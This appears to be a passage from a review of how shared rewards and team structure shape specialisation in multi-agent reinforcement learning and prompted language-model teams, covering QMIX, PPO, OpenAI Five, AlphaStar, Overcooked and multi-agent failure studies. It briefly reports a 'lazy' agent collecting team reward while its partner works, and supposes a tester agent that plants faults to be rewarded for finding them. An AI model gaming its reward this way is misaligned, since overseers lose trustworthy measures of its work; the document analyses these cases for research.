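Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, used a different approach. Each agent learns a value *Q*ᵢ for each of its possible actions and takes the action with the highest value. If the agents learn these values separately, each one's estimates keep going out of date as the others change their behaviour, and in StarCraft II battles such agents never learned to win consistently. Sunehag and colleagues had proposed training the values together so that their sum predicts the team's result. QMIX replaces the sum with a network that can combine them in more complicated ways, subject to one restriction:

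∂*Q*team / ∂*Q*ᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent *i*.

Another network sets the mixing network's weights for each state of the battle but never makes them negative, so the team value cannot fall when a member's value rises. The best joint action is therefore the one in which every agent takes its own best action. With eight units and ten actions each, finding it means comparing 80 values instead of 100 million.

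Rashid and colleagues used a small game to show where the plain sum fails. Agent 1 first chooses between a safe option, which gives a reward of 7 whatever happens next, and a risky one, after which both agents choose A or B. The reward is then 8 if both choose B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. The sum that best fits the four possible outcomes gives two Bs a value of only 6.5, so the agents trained with a sum chose the safe option. The agents trained with QMIX learned the correct value and received 8.

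There are still simple tables that QMIX can't represent, and one of them is a basic division of labour. Suppose two identical marines must split two jobs, drawing fire in front and shooting from behind:

| | Marine 2 in front | Marine 2 behind |
|---|---|---|
| Marine 1 in front | 0 | 10 |
| Marine 1 behind | 10 | 0 |

*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the restriction keeps each agent's ranking of its own actions the same whatever the others do. If marine 1 values the front at least as highly as the rear, the estimated team value with both marines in front can't be lower than with marine 1 behind and marine 2 in front, but the true values are 0 and 10, respectively. If marine 1 prefers the rear, the same contradiction arises when marine 2 is at the rear.

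If training covers all four combinations equally often, one of the closest fits assigns 10 to one of the good splits and 3.3 to the other three combinations. The marines then play well, always with the same one in front. An equally close fit assigns 6.7 to both good splits and to the useless combination of both marines in front, so the pair may choose that combination and fail.

The difficulty shrinks when the units differ, because each agent can choose according to the kind of unit it controls. QMIX's advantage was largest in armies of mixed units. In one such battle, its zealots, which fight at close range, learned to block the enemy's zealots while its stalkers shot from a safe distance. Agents trained with the plain sum ran to the left and then attacked whatever came into range. In the two largest mixed armies, they did worse than a rule that sent each unit at the nearest enemy. All these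 agents received only a team reward, so a team reward can produce specialists, at least where the game already gives the members different abilities.

### Plain PPO on the team reward

Later work cast doubt on the need for such special methods. The group-relative method descends from a policy-gradient method called proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) applied PPO to teams in two ways. In independent PPO, each agent compares the team's result with an estimate based on its own observations. In multi-agent PPO, that estimate can also use information about the whole game during training. Neither version calculates a counterfactual for each member.

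On 23 StarCraft II battles, both versions did at least as well as QMIX on most. Many of the battles were easy enough for every method to win more than 90% of the time. These are some of the harder ones, with median win rates in per cent:

| Battle | QMIX | Independent PPO | Multi-agent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 marines against 30 | 39.1 | 69.5 | 93.8 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 9.4 | 84.4 | 88.3 |
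| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 and 6 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 84.4 |
| Mixed infantry with air support ("MMM2") | 87.5 | 86.7 | 90.6 |

The comparison was reasonably fair. Yu and colleagues reimplemented QMIX, tried just as many settings for it, and trained all three methods until they stopped improving or reached 10 million steps, with six runs each. They did not test COMA, but they cite earlier work in which QMIX clearly beat it. PPO also did much better in short football exercises. With three attackers against one defender, for example, it scored in 88% of attempts, compared with 8% for QMIX.

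These results come from conditions that make credit easier to assign than in most language-model teams. The agents could practise for millions of steps. In the football exercises the shared reward was the sum of detailed individual rewards, and in the StarCraft tasks of Rashid and colleagues the team earned points for damage as it happened, whereas a software team may get only one score at the end. Information about the whole game mattered more in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. With two players, independent and multi-agent PPO scored about the same (24.0 and 23.9 out of 25), but with five players independent PPO fell to 20.8 and multi-agent PPO only to 23.0.

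There is some evidence that explicit roles speed up learning in mixed teams. Yu and colleagues also compared multi-agent PPO with published results for RODE, which learns a set of roles for agents to choose from. With the same number of training steps, PPO matched or beat RODE in 10 of 14 battles. But RODE's three largest leads over the stronger version of PPO all came in battles with mixed armies, including 89.8% against 51.6% on MMM2. Longer training closed that gap, and the results varied a lot between runs.

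*ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) had earlier added learned roles to QMIX. One network turns an agent's current observation into a role, which is a short list of numbers, and another turns the role into the weights of that agent's policy. One extra loss trains roles to be recognisable from behaviour, and another trains any two agents either to have similar roles or to behave differently. During a battle, roles depended at first on position and later on remaining health, so that the healthiest unit would move forward to protect injured ones. This falls between context-level and weight-level specialisation because the agents share one trained system, which gives each agent its own weights and changes them from moment to moment.

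### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, the system that beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019, used PPO on a far larger scale. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes five copies of one network with about 159 million parameters. The copies had identical weights and nearly identical observations, because players on a Dota team share what they can see. Each copy also received an input showing which hero it controlled.

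A game lasts about 45 minutes, and waiting for a win or loss makes learning slow. OpenAI therefore rewarded many smaller events. Some rewards went to the whole team, such as 5 points for winning. Others went to one hero, such as 0.006 for each unit of gold gained and −1 for dying. Individual rewards make credit clearer but can discourage sacrifice. OpenAI handled this by blending each hero's own reward ρᵢ with the average ρ̄ over all five heroes:

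*r*ᵢ = (1 − τ) ρᵢ + τ ρ̄.

The number τ is called team spirit. At τ = 0 each hero receives only its own reward, and at τ = 1 all five receive the team's average reward. Suppose a hero loses 1 point by dying to distract the enemy, while a teammate uses the distraction to collect 500 gold, worth 3 points. The average over the five heroes is (3 − 1) / 5 = 0.4.

| Team spirit τ | Reward of the hero that died | Reward of the teammate |
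|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 3 |
| 0.3 | −0.58 | 2.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The sacrifice helps the team, but the hero that makes it gains only once τ is above about 0.71.

In the original run, OpenAI raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1.0. In a second run, called Rerun, team spirit started at 0.3 and rose gradually to 0.8 from day 13. OpenAI planned a further increase to 1.0, but Rerun matched the original's skill before then. It later won over 98% of games against the original's final version. Full sharing was therefore not necessary for that level of play, but the comparison can't isolate its effect because Rerun also used the finished training set-up from the start.

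Berner and colleagues started τ low because sharing rewards adds noise to the gradient. A new player has to learn basic skills, such as when to attack, and at τ = 1 a well-timed attack may earn a negative reward because a teammate elsewhere has just died. If the five heroes' rewards vary independently and equally, the noise from the four teammates at τ = 1 is twice as large as the variation from the hero's own actions. At τ = 0.3 it is only about 16% as large. Once the heroes can fight competently, the noise matters less, and it becomes more important to reward them for helping one another.

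Individual rewards helped but were not strictly necessary. In a small experiment, OpenAI removed all rewards except the one for the final result. The team learned more slowly and played the early game worse, but it still learned to coordinate fights and consistently beat a hand-written opponent.

The trained team divided resources unequally, concentrating them on its strongest heroes as human teams do. A hero rewarded only for its own gold would have had little reason to leave any for a teammate. OpenAI designed part of this division of labour by hand. Fixed rules decided most purchases, and a hero lost points for each second it spent in the wrong part of the map. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, playing with 17 of the game's 117 heroes. These games show how strong the team was, but not how it compares with a differently organised AI team on the same budget.

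### The AlphaStar league

DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) played full one-on-one games of StarCraft II. A single agent commanded the whole army, so the division of labour was between agents that trained against one another rather than between teammates. Unlike the copies in OpenAI Five, these agents had separate weights, so they formed a population in the full sense.

The usual way to train an agent for a two-player game is self-play, in which it practises against itself. In StarCraft II, strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so an agent may keep learning to beat its latest version while forgetting how to beat older ones. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) reports that self-play alone was not sufficient to produce strong StarCraft agents. DeepMind's alternative was a league with three kinds of agent, as *A Survey on Self-play Methods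 in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out:

| Agent | Opponents | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | itself, other main agents and saved copies of all kinds of agent | the league saves copies regularly and never resets it |
| Main exploiter | main agents | the league saves a copy once it wins often or after a set time, then resets it |
| League exploiter | saved copies of all kinds of agent | the league saves a copy once it wins often, and may then reset it |

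Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agent. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) describes them as playing only against its latest version, while *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) includes earlier versions too. League exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can counter. When an exploiter succeeds, a saved copy of it becomes an opponent for the main agent, which then has to learn a defence.

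The matchmaking method, called prioritised fictitious self-play, favours opponents that the main agent still often loses to. Suppose the main agent beats three saved opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. Under a simple rule that picks opponents in proportion to how often the main agent loses to them, it would play them in 7%, 36% and 57% of its games. If opponents were chosen uniformly, it would play a third of its games against an opponent it nearly always beats. Old opponents stay available, so if the main agent forgets how to beat a strategy, it soon faces that strategy more often.

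In DeepMind's ablations, adding exploiters made the main agents stronger and the league harder to exploit. Exploiters also take a lot of computation to train. *TStarBot-X* (2020), which reimplemented AlphaStar with fewer resources, found that one training period for exploiters would take more than ten days if they practised for as many steps as in AlphaStar. AlphaStar's exploiters could become competitive within one period only because they restarted from a model that had already learned from human games.

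*An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) applied the same idea to football and divided the exploiters' work further. One exploiter attacked to test the main agent's defence, and another defended to test its attack.

The exploiters do not share the main agent's goal in any of the senses set out at the start. A main exploiter is rewarded when the main agent loses, so their objectives in each game are opposed. An exploiter helps the main agent improve only because the league uses the exploiter's wins to train it. If the exploiter could stop the main agent from learning a defence, it would keep winning and get more reward. Only AlphaStar's designers had the common goal of a robust main agent, and they built it into the matchmaking, the saved copies and the resets.

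This arrangement helps the software team because a tester rewarded for finding faults has no incentive to approve bad code. But its usefulness depends on limiting what the members can do. An exploiter in a game can affect the main agent only by playing against it, whereas a tester that could edit the code might plant faults and be rewarded for finding them.

### Specialists from competition

Competition can also lead agents to new strategies without a league of assigned opponents. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek and identified six successive phases of strategy. In one phase, agents built shelters from movable boxes, which led their opponents to discover that they could use ramps to get over obstacles. Many of the strategies needed coordination, and teammates can split the work of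 building a shelter, but sharing out boxes for one round is a looser division of labour than having lasting specialists.

In *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, Li (2026) makes the stronger claim that competition alone produces specialists. Several learners predicted things such as weather or traffic under changing conditions, and only the best learner in each round was updated. A learner that happened to do well in storms therefore practised more on storms. On an index from 0 (no preference) to 1 (a single condition), the learners averaged 0.75 with a bonus for performing well in their preferred condition. Without the bonus they still scored above 0.30, compared with about 0.13 for random behaviour and less than 0.20 for QMIX and multi-agent PPO.

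The populations predicted 26.5% better than ones whose members were all alike. But the index measures how narrow each learner is, so it would still be 1 if every learner specialised in storms. Li's proof that identical learners can't settle into a stable arrangement when learners outnumber conditions also relies on the mistaken assumption that a niche becomes less crowded when a learner joins it. If eight learners were spread evenly over four equally valuable conditions, a learner that moved would face two rivals instead of one, so identical pairs could stay together indefinitely.

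## Overcooked and Cleanup: when a shared reward produces specialists

The mixed armies in StarCraft II had different abilities from the start, and ROMA used extra losses to make roles form. Researchers have used two simple games, Overcooked and Cleanup, to find out when agents divide the work even though they start out alike and receive only a team reward.

Overcooked puts two cooks in a small grid kitchen. To make onion soup, they carry three onions to a pot, let the soup cook, put it in a dish and take it to the serving station. In most kitchens either cook can do any step. Each delivery earns both cooks the same reward (*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, 2021).

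Cleanup has seven agents, a river and an orchard. Dirt builds up in the river, and the apples grow back only while the dirt stays below a threshold. Agents score a point for eating an apple and nothing for cleaning. With individual rewards, each agent would do best if the others did the cleaning. A team reward removes that conflict because cleaners and eaters get the same reward. The agents still have to learn that some of them should clean while others eat.

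### When a task favours specialists

The researchers who measured specialisation with the Jensen-Shannon divergence proposed in 2025 that specialisation depends on how much of a task several agents can do at the same time. If two cooks can each make whole soups without getting in each other's way, they don't need to split up the steps. But if they would have to queue for the same pot, it may be better for one to fetch onions while the other serves.

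The account adapts Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that gives the speed-up from running a program on several processors. For a task made up of several steps, the speed-up from *N* agents is at most

*S* = 1 / Σᵢ ( *f*ᵢ / min(*N*, *C*ᵢ) ).

Here *f*ᵢ is the share of a lone agent's time that step *i* takes, and *C*ᵢ is the number of agents that can do step *i* at once. The formula applies to generalists, which each do the whole task. If *S* equals *N*, no agent has to queue and specialists have no advantage. The further *S* falls below *N*, the more specialisation the account predicts.

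Suppose a lone cook spends 10 time steps loading onions, 10 waiting for the soup to cook and 5 serving it. The shares are then 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. For two cooks, the result depends on the kitchen:

| Kitchen | Can load at once | Can cook at once | Can serve at once | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pots, open floor | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 / (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 2 |
| One pot, open floor | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 / (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.1) ≈ 1.43 |
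| One pot, narrow passage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 / (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 1 |

In the last kitchen, a second generalist would add nothing.

To test this account, the researchers trained pairs of agents with separate networks in 3,200 versions of the kitchen and kept the best of five runs for each. Early in training, the agents also earned bonuses for useful steps, so the reward was not yet purely shared. As predicted, the two cooks' behaviour diverged more in kitchens with one pot (0.77 on average) than in those with two (0.57). Average divergence also rose from 0.61 in the kitchens with the fewest spatial bottlenecks to 0.86 in those with the most.

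The prediction for individual kitchens was much weaker. The correlation between *S* and the divergence was −0.49. Using *S* to classify teams as specialists (a divergence of at least 0.5) or generalists gave the right answer 74.2% of the time. But 74.9% of the teams were specialists, so always guessing "specialist" would have been right slightly more often. *S* was still somewhat informative, since more than three quarters of the generalist teams were classified correctly, but over half of the teams classified as generalists were specialists.

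It did better in a second experiment, in which every kitchen was five squares by five. The correlation strengthened to −0.67 and the accuracy rose to 90.9%, and only 58% of the teams were specialists. Adding a second pot cut the average divergence from 0.68 to 0.28 and raised the average reward from 14.9 to 18.9.

Agents specialised more when a larger kitchen gave them more to learn. In a third experiment, the researchers enlarged a kitchen without changing the best strategy. For three-onion soup, that strategy was for both cooks to do every step, which would give a divergence of 0. From the smallest kitchen to the largest, the average divergence rose from 0.31 to 0.75 and the reward fell from 13.7 to 6.7. When the added space gave the agents nothing more to explore, the reward still fell, to 6.5, but the divergence showed no clear trend. So agents can specialise either because the task favours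 it or because they have failed to learn the whole job.

The formula also assumes that the agents are equally capable, so it doesn't cover the mixed StarCraft armies. It ignores coordination overhead and assumes that the steps never overlap, although a cook could fetch the next onions while a soup is cooking.

*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* examines how the reward, rather than the workspace, can favour specialists. It splits the team reward into a rule that turns the agents' efforts on each task into a score for that task and a rule that combines the task scores. In one example, two agents each divide one unit of effort between two tasks, and the team's reward is the lower of the two task scores. If a task's score is the largest effort that any one agent put into it, two agents that both split their effort evenly earn 0.5, while two that specialise in different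 tasks earn 1. If the score is instead the sum of the efforts, both teams earn 1, so the reward no longer favours specialists.

### Private adapters and the collapse to identical behaviour

Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, trained teams of language models on both games. The models have roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The members of a team share a base model, whose weights stay frozen. Each member has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the base model's behaviour.

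The adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The base model multiplies its input by a large matrix *W*, while agent *i* multiplies it by *W* + *B*ᵢ*A*ᵢ, where *B*ᵢ and *A*ᵢ are thin matrices. If *W* is 2,500 by 2,500, it contains 6.25 million weights. With a rank of 32, which Mao and Perrault used for Cleanup, *B*ᵢ and *A*ᵢ together contain only 160,000. Each agent can therefore specialise through its own weights without the team having to store seven complete models.

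Training uses the group-relative method on the team reward, as in the first section, but each adapter learns only from its own agent's decisions.

The models could not play using the games' basic controls. In Cleanup, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model fired its cleaning beam in 95.8% of its decisions and never turned to face the dirt. Training on these controls didn't help, because nearly every game scored zero, leaving no advantage to learn from. Mao and Perrault therefore gave each agent a menu of currently feasible short plans, such as cleaning the dirt at a certain spot, and a conventional planning program worked out the movements. A much larger model, Claude Opus 4.8, had drafted the options from the game's code.

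The table shows average results for the 4-billion-parameter model over 20 test games. Commons Harvest is a third game, in which seven agents eat apples from six patches and a patch dies if they eat its last apple.

| Set-up (all with the menu) | Cleanup, apples | Overcooked, soups | Commons Harvest, apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.20 | 76.63 |
| Trained, one shared adapter | 0.10 | 2.25 | 90.44 |
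| Trained, private adapters | 93.25 | 6.80 | 95.68 |

In Cleanup, three of the seven agents with private adapters became eaters, three cleaned the river and ate nothing, and one barely moved. Nobody had told them which roles to take. The three cleaners would have scored zero under individual rewards, so this is a clear case of a team reward supporting work that earns nothing by itself.

With one shared adapter, all seven agents behaved alike. A simplified case with two agents shows why. Suppose both see nearly the same thing, and the team succeeds only if one cleans while the other eats. If they share all their weights, both clean with the same probability *q*, and the team succeeds with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). This cannot exceed 50%, because any change that makes one agent clean more often does the same to the other.

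With private weights, the agents can clean with different probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂, and the team succeeds with probability

*q*₁(1 − *q*₂) + *q*₂(1 − *q*₁).

If one agent happens to clean 60% of the time and the other 40%, success rises to 52%. The first agent can now raise the team's reward by cleaning more and the second by cleaning less, so training widens the gap until each has a settled role. Which agent becomes the cleaner depends on chance factors such as the random starting values of its adapter.

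Mao and Perrault saw this problem when training the shared adapter. The team occasionally scored about 55 apples in a round, when the single policy happened to do something useful, but its score then fell as the other half of the work went undone. In Commons Harvest, which needs no lasting roles, the shared adapter did nearly as well as the private ones.

The comparison between shared and private adapters shows that private adapters made specialisation much easier to find, but the paper's conclusion that a single shared adapter cannot hold two roles is too strong. Each agent's prompt includes its number and position, which a shared network could learn to treat as a role label. The five copies of OpenAI Five had identical weights and still played different heroes. The comparison also rests on a single training run.

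Private adapters alone did not produce specialists, either. When the agents wrote their commands freely instead of choosing from a menu, all seven ate apples and the main eater changed from game to game. That team still averaged 59.7 apples, nearly two thirds of what the specialists collected. Results with the menu varied between runs. Five runs of a 2-billion-parameter model averaged 105.7 apples, with a standard deviation of 50.7. Mao and Perrault examined the division of labour in only one run.

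### High reward without cooperation

The Overcooked team in the table raised its average from 0.2 soups to 6.8, with little sign that its two agents had learned to cook together. It played in Asymmetric Advantages, a kitchen where the cooks work in separate halves, each with access to everything needed for a soup. One agent chose to load onions about 69% of the time and also handled the later steps. The other chose to wait about 72% of the time. Neither ever put anything on a counter for its partner to pick up.

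Training produced something close to the "lazy agent" of the first section, because the waiting agent received the team reward for every soup its partner made. This differs from what the parallelisability account would favour, which is two generalists, since both cooks could work at once in this kitchen.

Mao and Perrault then ran each agent alone in the same kitchen. One delivered 4 soups and the other 2, so each had learned the whole job. But neither came close to the pair's 6.8, which is hard to reconcile with their description of one agent doing the entire task. The waiting agent may have contributed more than its 72% suggests, or its absence may have put the other agent in situations it had not learned to handle. They also did not train a single agent with the whole team's budget, so the experiment doesn't show whether two cooks were a better use of that budget than one.

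In another kitchen, Forced Coordination, the ingredients were on one side and the pots and serving station on the other, so the cooks had to pass ingredients across the counter to deliver any soup. The trained team averaged 7.57 soups there, while each agent alone delivered none, as the layout guarantees. The same training method that produced cooperation in this kitchen let one agent idle when the task did not require both.

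In Commons Harvest, training changed the team's behaviour more than its reward. In a separate test, training raised the average from 76.7 apples to 98.3, a 28% increase, although Mao and Perrault describe the reward as nearly flat. The untrained team had destroyed all six patches by about halfway through the game, whereas the trained team kept about 2.5 alive to the end. Roughly two agents harvested while the others waited.

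A count of each agent's actions also needs interpreting, because waiting was a wasted opportunity in the kitchen but useful restraint in the orchard. Mao and Perrault cite work by Biswas and colleagues, who likewise found that Overcooked teams could earn high rewards with very little dependence between the players. A rising team reward shows that the team is getting better at the task, but not that its members are helping one another.

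### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that do cooperate may do so only with the partners they trained with. Many tasks have several equally good ways to coordinate, and a team needs to settle on one. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen called Counter Circuit, where passing onions over the middle counter is efficient but needs close cooperation. A cook that has learned to wait at the counter for onions will wait in vain if its new partner carries them round instead, even if both cooks were excellent in their original teams.

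Researchers test for such private conventions with cross-play, in which they pair agents from separate training runs. Suppose two cooks have to circle a counter in a corridor too narrow for them to pass each other. If half the training runs settle on clockwise and half on anticlockwise, about half of the mixed pairs will collide. Researchers can't detect this problem from the original teams' rewards, because every team does perfectly with its own members.

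When agents specialise, a new partner may have the wrong job as well as the wrong habits. In Cleanup, chance partly decides which agents become cleaners, so a team assembled from several runs might contain seven eaters. *Too Many Specialists* (Panny, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2026) studies inefficiencies and bottlenecks of this general kind in ad hoc teams, whose members have not coordinated beforehand.

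One remedy is to train an agent with a varied population of partners, so that no single convention always works. This requires partners that differ in useful ways. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) instead varies the kitchens, training a single policy to cooperate with itself across many layouts. Its generator can produce 1.16 × 10¹⁷ layouts and simulate 10 million steps a minute. Even at one step per layout, visiting them all would take about 22,000 years, so the policy cannot memorise a routine for each kitchen and has to learn ways of cooperating that still work when the layout changes.

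In cross-play, this policy did better than agents trained with a population of partners. It also earned higher cooperation scores than those agents when playing with people, and participants rated it above the leading methods. This suggests that varying the task can partly substitute for varying the partners. It is less clear that the method works by preventing private conventions. Two agents could learn the same habit in every kitchen, such as always giving way on the left, and still clash with a partner that gives way on the right.

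Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, offer a simpler explanation for much of the trouble agents have with unfamiliar partners in the original game. An agent that trains with one partner sees only the situations that this partner creates. If a stranger leaves an onion in an odd place or stands where the old partner never stood, the agent plays badly because it has had no practice with such situations. When the researchers added situations that unfamiliar partners might create to the training, they found that this lack of practice accounted for most of the failures. They conclude that the original Overcooked is not a suitable test of coordination with strangers. If they are right, training in many kitchens may help mainly by giving agents a wider range of practice.

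Gessler and colleagues' own version of the game includes tasks for which wider practice is not enough. In some, players have to work out a shared protocol during the game with a partner they have never met. The researchers argue that these tasks need new methods for training agents to adapt to a partner as they play.

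## Prompted teams: what specialists achieve without joint training

The agents in Overcooked and Cleanup had to learn their roles because nobody told them what to do. Large language models can follow instructions, so developers can assign one model to plan, others to search and another to check, without changing the models' weights. Because a prompted team needs no training, a trained team has to beat it to justify the expense of training.

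### Anthropic's research system

A well-documented example is the subject of Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). Anthropic develops the Claude models, and its system answers research questions by searching the web and other sources:

1. A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan outside its own history, because the system cuts off any history longer than 200,000 tokens.
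2. The lead creates subagents and gives each a part of the question.
3. The subagents search at the same time, each with its own history, and report their findings.
4. The lead merges the findings and decides whether to create more subagents.
5. A citation agent matches the claims in the finished report to their sources.

A team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal research test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split up the list and found the answers, while the single agent searched one item at a time and failed.

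Anthropic's teams also typically used nearly four times as many tokens as its single agents (about 15 times as many as a chat, compared with about 4 times). Anthropic doesn't report a comparison in which both used the same number of tokens, so the 90.2% can't be credited to teamwork alone. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95%.

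Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they spend enough tokens on the problem. But the evidence is a correlation from a different test than the one that produced the 90.2% figure, and it doesn't show that one agent could have used the same tokens equally well. A single agent's history fills up as it searches, whereas each subagent starts with an empty history and passes on only what matters.

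Early versions of the system divided the work badly. Some created 50 subagents for a simple query. When a lead agent's only instruction was to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the 2021 car chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic fixed much of this with longer prompts, which required the lead to give every subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on sources and clear boundaries. The prompts also specified how many agents to use: one for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. Much of the judgement about how to divide the work therefore came from Anthropic's engineers.

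### How prompted teams fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied such problems in seven popular team systems. They collected 1,642 traces (complete records of runs) on programming, mathematics and general assistant tasks. The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks. Most ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now well out of date.

To find out what went wrong, six experts read about 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines, without a list of failures fixed in advance. Three annotators then labelled small batches independently and revised the definitions until they agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). This gave 14 kinds of failure in three categories.

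The first category, system design, covers failures that often stem from the instructions or the set-up. The most common were repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task was finished (12.4%) and not following the task's requirements (11.8%). Losing earlier context accounted for 2.8%, and disobeying an assigned role for only 1.5%. The models mostly kept to their roles, but that did not make them an effective team. The second category is misalignment between agents, such as withholding information, and the third is poor checking of the work.

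OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection. When Cemri and colleagues compared it with human experts, it found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported were correct. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that different models acting as judges can disagree about the detailed cause of a failure even when given identical inputs. The broad picture is probably more reliable than the reported percentages of failures. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), samples of 50 out of 3,211 failed runs were enough to find every broad category of failure, but finding the rarest specific labels took thousands of runs.

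In one trace from Cemri and colleagues, a Phone Agent used an app on behalf of a Supervisor Agent. The app required usernames in a particular format, but the Phone Agent did not pass this on, and the Supervisor did not ask for clarification. The logins failed repeatedly, and the task failed as a result. A single agent doing both jobs would have had the format requirement in its own history and would not have needed to pass it on.

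Some failures are easy to repair. In ChatDev, a simulated software company, the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion before the agent playing the chief executive had agreed. Giving the chief executive the final say helped raise the success rate by 9.4%.

### Which tasks are worth dividing

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four team designs on six kinds of task, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the independent design, agents never communicate, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In the centralised design, an orchestrator assigns and checks the work. In the decentralised design, the agents debate. The hybrid design has an orchestrator and discussion between agents. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

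| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 (centralised) | about 55 (independent) |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8 | 34.7 (decentralised) | about 21 (independent) |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9 | 66.4 (decentralised) | about 56 (independent) |
| System administration and similar | 34.4 | 35.0 (independent) | 27.8 (centralised) |
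| Repairing software | 52.2 | 51.1 (hybrid) | 44.4 (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 (hybrid) | 17.0 (independent) |

Averaged over all tasks and designs, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. The software and system administration results come from only 20 tasks each, so small differences there mean little.

Financial analysis benefited from a team because it splits into parts that agents can do at the same time. One agent read news and regulation, another read the companies' official filings, and a third looked at operations. Even the independent agents reached about 55%, roughly 70% of the way from the single agent to the best team. Most of the gain therefore came from covering more material, and the rest from coordination.

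In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the item. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, another check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third do the crafting. As in the kitchen with one pot and a narrow passage, the extra agents added nothing, and here the team also spent effort on messages.

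Kim and colleagues say they matched the total number of reasoning tokens, but their figures for successes per thousand tokens imply that the teams used between 1.3 and 4.8 times as many tokens as the single agent. By the rule from *PACE*, this makes the teams' losses more convincing, because the single agent won with fewer tokens, and makes their gain in financial analysis less certain.

They also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule held for 15 of 16 further combinations of model and task. But with only six kinds of task, the effect behind it is not statistically significant under their strictest test, and the table has clear exceptions. A single agent did almost equally well at financial analysis and system administration, yet a centralised team did 81% better than the single agent at the first and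 19% worse at the second. Whether a team helps seems to depend more on how far the work can be split than on how hard it is.

The choice of model for each role mattered too. In the web search task, centralised teams with a weak orchestrator and strong subagents beat those with a strong orchestrator and weak subagents in all three model families. Anthropic's research system, by contrast, had used its stronger model as the lead agent.

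### How errors spread between agents

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised ones. These figures are estimates, based on tokens in the traces, of the extra work that failures cause. For independent teams, the figure can't measure errors passing from agent to agent, because the agents never communicate. The effect is much smaller when measured by failed tasks. Independent teams failed 63% of the time and single agents 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. Error amplification also did not significantly predict performance once Kim and colleagues had accounted for the other features of a team.

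Single agents left out something established earlier in 16–25% of cases. An orchestrator that checked the parts against one another reduced this to 8.3%, while the rate for teams whose members worked independently was 24.1%. Coordination also introduced new errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, which affected 1.8% of cases in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules.

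When agents work in sequence, each may assume that the previous one has done the checking. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a forecasting team whose later members gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier members' evidence had any substance. In another case, the agents criticised one another's forecasts, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view.

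Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of whether a group can use what one member knows. Four agents had to choose between two options, for instance in hiring or buying property. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, and facts that only individual members had showed which was right. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, compared with 17–36% for groups of the other Claude models.

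Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistake even if they have no contact with each other. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents starting work on a game gave their branch of the code the same name.

### Sharing progress during the task

The strongest evidence for untrained teams comes from agents with no assigned roles. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, gave identical agents the same goal and a shared workspace. Each agent first had to claim an approach that no teammate had taken. The agents then posted results, failures and scores to a common log, and could adopt a teammate's approach only if it had clearly scored better.

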